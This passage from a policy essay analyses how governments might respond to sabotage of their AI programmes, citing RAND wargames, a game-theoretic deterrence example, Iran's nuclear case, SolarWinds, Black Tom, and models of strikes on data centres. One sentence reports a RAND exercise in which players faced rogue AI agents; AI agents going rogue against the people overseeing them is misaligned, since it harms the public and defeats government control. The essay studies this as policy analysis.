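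Two exercises that the research organisation RAND published in October 2025 come closer to the victim's position. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, players who faced an ambitious Chinese AI programme often called for more investment and looser energy regulation. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players who faced rogue AI agents concluded that, before a crisis begins, a government needs a detailed response plan and the means to analyse an attack quickly. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a 2026 exercise in which members of Congress dealt with cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis, but the attacks were mainly on transport.

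RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory rather than human players. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would be better off if neither sabotaged the other than if both did, but each gains by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth three points to each side and mutual sabotage one, while a side that sabotages alone gets four and its victim gets none. Sabotage then gains a side one point whether or not the other side also sabotages.

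The victim's response can change this. If retaliation would take two points from the saboteur, sabotage is no longer worthwhile once the chance of retaliation is above 50%. These scores are invented, and RAND found that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry worse. But the example shows why a government that quietly removes an implant to avoid a confrontation may also teach its rival that planting another one is safe.

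### Whether Iran can stand in for a great power

Iran had few good ways to retaliate. It had no nuclear weapons, and a war with Israel could have brought in the United States. Its restraint may be a poor guide to how the United States or China would behave, since weak states may hold back because they fear what comes next. But the American teams in Schneider's games also held back while playing the stronger side, perhaps because a strong state loses little by not retaliating.

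Nuclear-armed states have rarely answered covert operations with force. The United States responded to the SolarWinds intrusion by sanctioning Russia and expelling ten of its diplomats. The measures were also a response to election interference, and the intrusion was espionage, so the case is an imperfect guide to how states respond to sabotage.

Corn and Jensen recount an older case that is a closer parallel. In the early 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union obtain sabotaged software, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. If the account is true, this was supply-chain sabotage of a nuclear-armed rival, apparently without retaliation. However, the story of the explosion rests largely on one American official's memoir, and former Soviet officials have denied it.

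*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Corn and Jensen's peacetime examples qualify the first point. In one, German agents blew up munitions bound for the Allies at Black Tom in New York harbour in 1916, while the United States was still neutral. An international commission did not hold Germany responsible until 1939, after the two countries had fought a war for other reasons. A great power can fail to respond to serious sabotage simply because it can't yet prove who did it.

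The Iranian case also differs because many governments disliked the nuclear programme more than they disliked sabotage. The Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. No comparable demand exists for AI training. An American or Chinese company could say its business was lawful, and its government might expect more sympathy and feel freer to retaliate.

Rebuilding with better machines is probably the part of Iran's response that a great power would be most likely to copy. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models what would happen if either country destroyed the other's AI data centres and chip factories. It estimates that strikes in the last year before superintelligence would delay the victim by no more than three years. The victim could also seize the surviving chips and give them to its leading company. In the model, handing over 90% of them nearly cancels the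 effect of a large one-off strike on both data centres and factories. After a smaller attack on the factories alone, the company could end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

The model covers physical strikes, and a government is less likely to take over an industry after an implant delays one company by a few weeks. But it could respond in smaller ways that also speed up the work, such as paying for new clusters or moving training to a guarded site. The United States could do this more easily than Iran because it has far more money and better access to chips. China's position is more awkward because it still depends partly on smuggled foreign chips, so it might have to buy replacements for its tampered servers from the same kind of middlemen who supplied them.
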